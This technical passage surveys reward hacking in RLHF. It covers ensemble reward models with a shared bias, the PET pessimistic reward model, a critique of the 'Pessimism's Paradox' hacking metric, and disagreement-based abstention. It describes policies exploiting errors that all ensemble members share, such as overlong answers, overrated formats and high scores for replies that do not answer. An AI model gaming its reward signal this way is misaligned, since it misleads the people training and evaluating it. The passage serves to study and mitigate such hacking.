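Some failures remained with every ensemble. Policies trained to write accurate summaries made them too short, those trained to write good summaries made them too long, and assistants overused stock formats. In one example, every ensemble member gave a high score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question.

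The reason is easiest to see if we split the score from member $k$ into the true reward, an error that all members share and an error of its own:

$$\hat r_k(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + e_k(y)$$

Averaging more members shrinks their individual errors $e_k$ but leaves the shared bias $b$ unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the members' shared, biased reward. Penalising the variance across members does not help either, because that variance does not contain $b$. For example, if annotators tended to prefer longer answers, all the members can learn that tendency from the same labels and agree on it.

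Ensembles may help more with gaps in the data. For example, if no comparison determines the score of an answer that cites an invented court case, ensemble members with different starting weights may score it differently. But if they all start from the same pretrained model, they may agree on a score that the data doesn't support.

### A reward model trained to doubt its own favourites

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build caution into a single reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

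$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\hat r] + \lambda\,L(\hat r)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses the reward model scores highest out of $n$ samples, the second is the average score of the reference policy's responses, and $L$ is the usual loss on the labelled comparisons. Each round of training draws new samples and lowers the scores of the current highest-scoring ones, unless that would make the model fit the labelled comparisons too badly. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count.

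Lowering a high score therefore worsens the fit to the labels only if the labels support that score. For the invented court case, weights of plus five and minus five fit the data equally well, and PET favours the negative weight as soon as answers with invented cases start winning.

On summaries of Reddit posts, fine-tuning with PET raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the pessimistic scores, with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference data but still did about as well as policies from DPO and χPO, which is based on a chi-squared penalty, or better. So a policy can move far from the reference data without harm if the grader is cautious about the right responses.

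PET's guarantee is narrower than that result, since it applies only to best-of-n and only in comparison with policies that the dataset covers. Reinforcement learning can reach responses that were not among the samples whose scores PET lowered, so the evidence that PET works there is experimental and comes from two fairly simple tasks. PET can also lower the score of an excellent answer because the data contained nothing like it, and too much pessimism would stop a policy from improving.

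### A case where more caution preceded more hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the case for caution. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each policy further by reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems. The reward was the average score of three small reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons.

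To measure hacking, they divided the score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and summed the positive differences over the run. They also measured how far the policy's responses were from the average UltraFeedback response in the reward model's internal representation. They used the standard deviation of the three scores as the ensemble's uncertainty.

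| β in DPO | Distance from the reward model's data | Ensemble uncertainty | Hacking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | Between the two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative policy stayed closest to the reward model's data, but the reward models' scores for its responses differed more from one another, and the hacking measure was more than four times as high.

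The evidence that caution caused the hacking is weak. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance cannot be right. The penalty during reinforcement learning also grew with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their starting point. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a policy's output less varied, but they measured almost the same variety in all three runs, and their proof implies that a higher $\beta$ should make the output more varied.

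The hacking measure is a bigger problem. In the least conservative run, the difference between the two ratios fell as low as minus 3 million, probably because one of the starting values was close to zero. If that value was the starting accuracy, almost any later correct answer would make the difference large and negative, and the run would count as nearly free of hacking whatever the reward models did.

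The distances and disagreements do not depend on that measure and are the more useful finding. They moved in opposite directions, so at most one of them can have been a good indicator of the reward models' errors in these runs.

### Distance, disagreement and abstention

Several methods depend on predicting which outputs a grader is likely to score wrongly. The grader could abstain on those outputs and leave them to people or to a stronger grader. During training, a developer could give them a low score (pessimism) or have people label them, which adds coverage. The usual candidates for a signal that predicts error are distance from the training data and disagreement within an ensemble.

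Distance looks like the weaker of the two. Sahoo and colleagues measured it from the average of the training responses, and an average can lie where there are no data. If half the training answers are short and informal and half are long and technical, an answer midway between them is close to the average but unlike anything in the data. Conversely, the policy trained on PET's scores was far from the reference data but performed well. Distance also treats all differences alike, although what matters is whether the data varied the features that make a given answer good or bad.

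Penalising disagreement between ensemble members helped in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, so disagreement clearly carries some information. It can reveal errors that differ between members but not errors they share. For example, an ensemble might misjudge 100 of 1,000 outputs, with its members agreeing on 40 of those errors. If the ensemble abstains on the other 60 errors and on 140 outputs it would have judged correctly, it still scores 800 outputs, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. That reduction would be well worth having for a fixed set of outputs.

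Optimisation can undo the gain. If outputs with high disagreement earn a low reward, the policy learns to avoid them but can still exploit the 40 errors on which all members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, found that policies converged on lengths and formats that the whole ensemble overrated. An abstention rule that works well on the reference model's outputs may therefore become less reliable during training, even as a fall in measured disagreement makes the grader look more trustworthy.

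The experiments on ensembles mostly test whether penalising disagreement produces a better policy. This doesn't show how often the grader is wrong when its members agree. Measuring that would require human labels on a trained policy's outputs, sorted by how much the members disagree. Sahoo and colleagues did compare uncertainty with their hacking measure over time, but their summary describes the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

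Until someone measures this, it is reasonable to use disagreement to choose which outputs people should label next, but low disagreement is a poor reason to trust the other outputs, because they may include a rare hazard that every member of the ensemble scores as safe.
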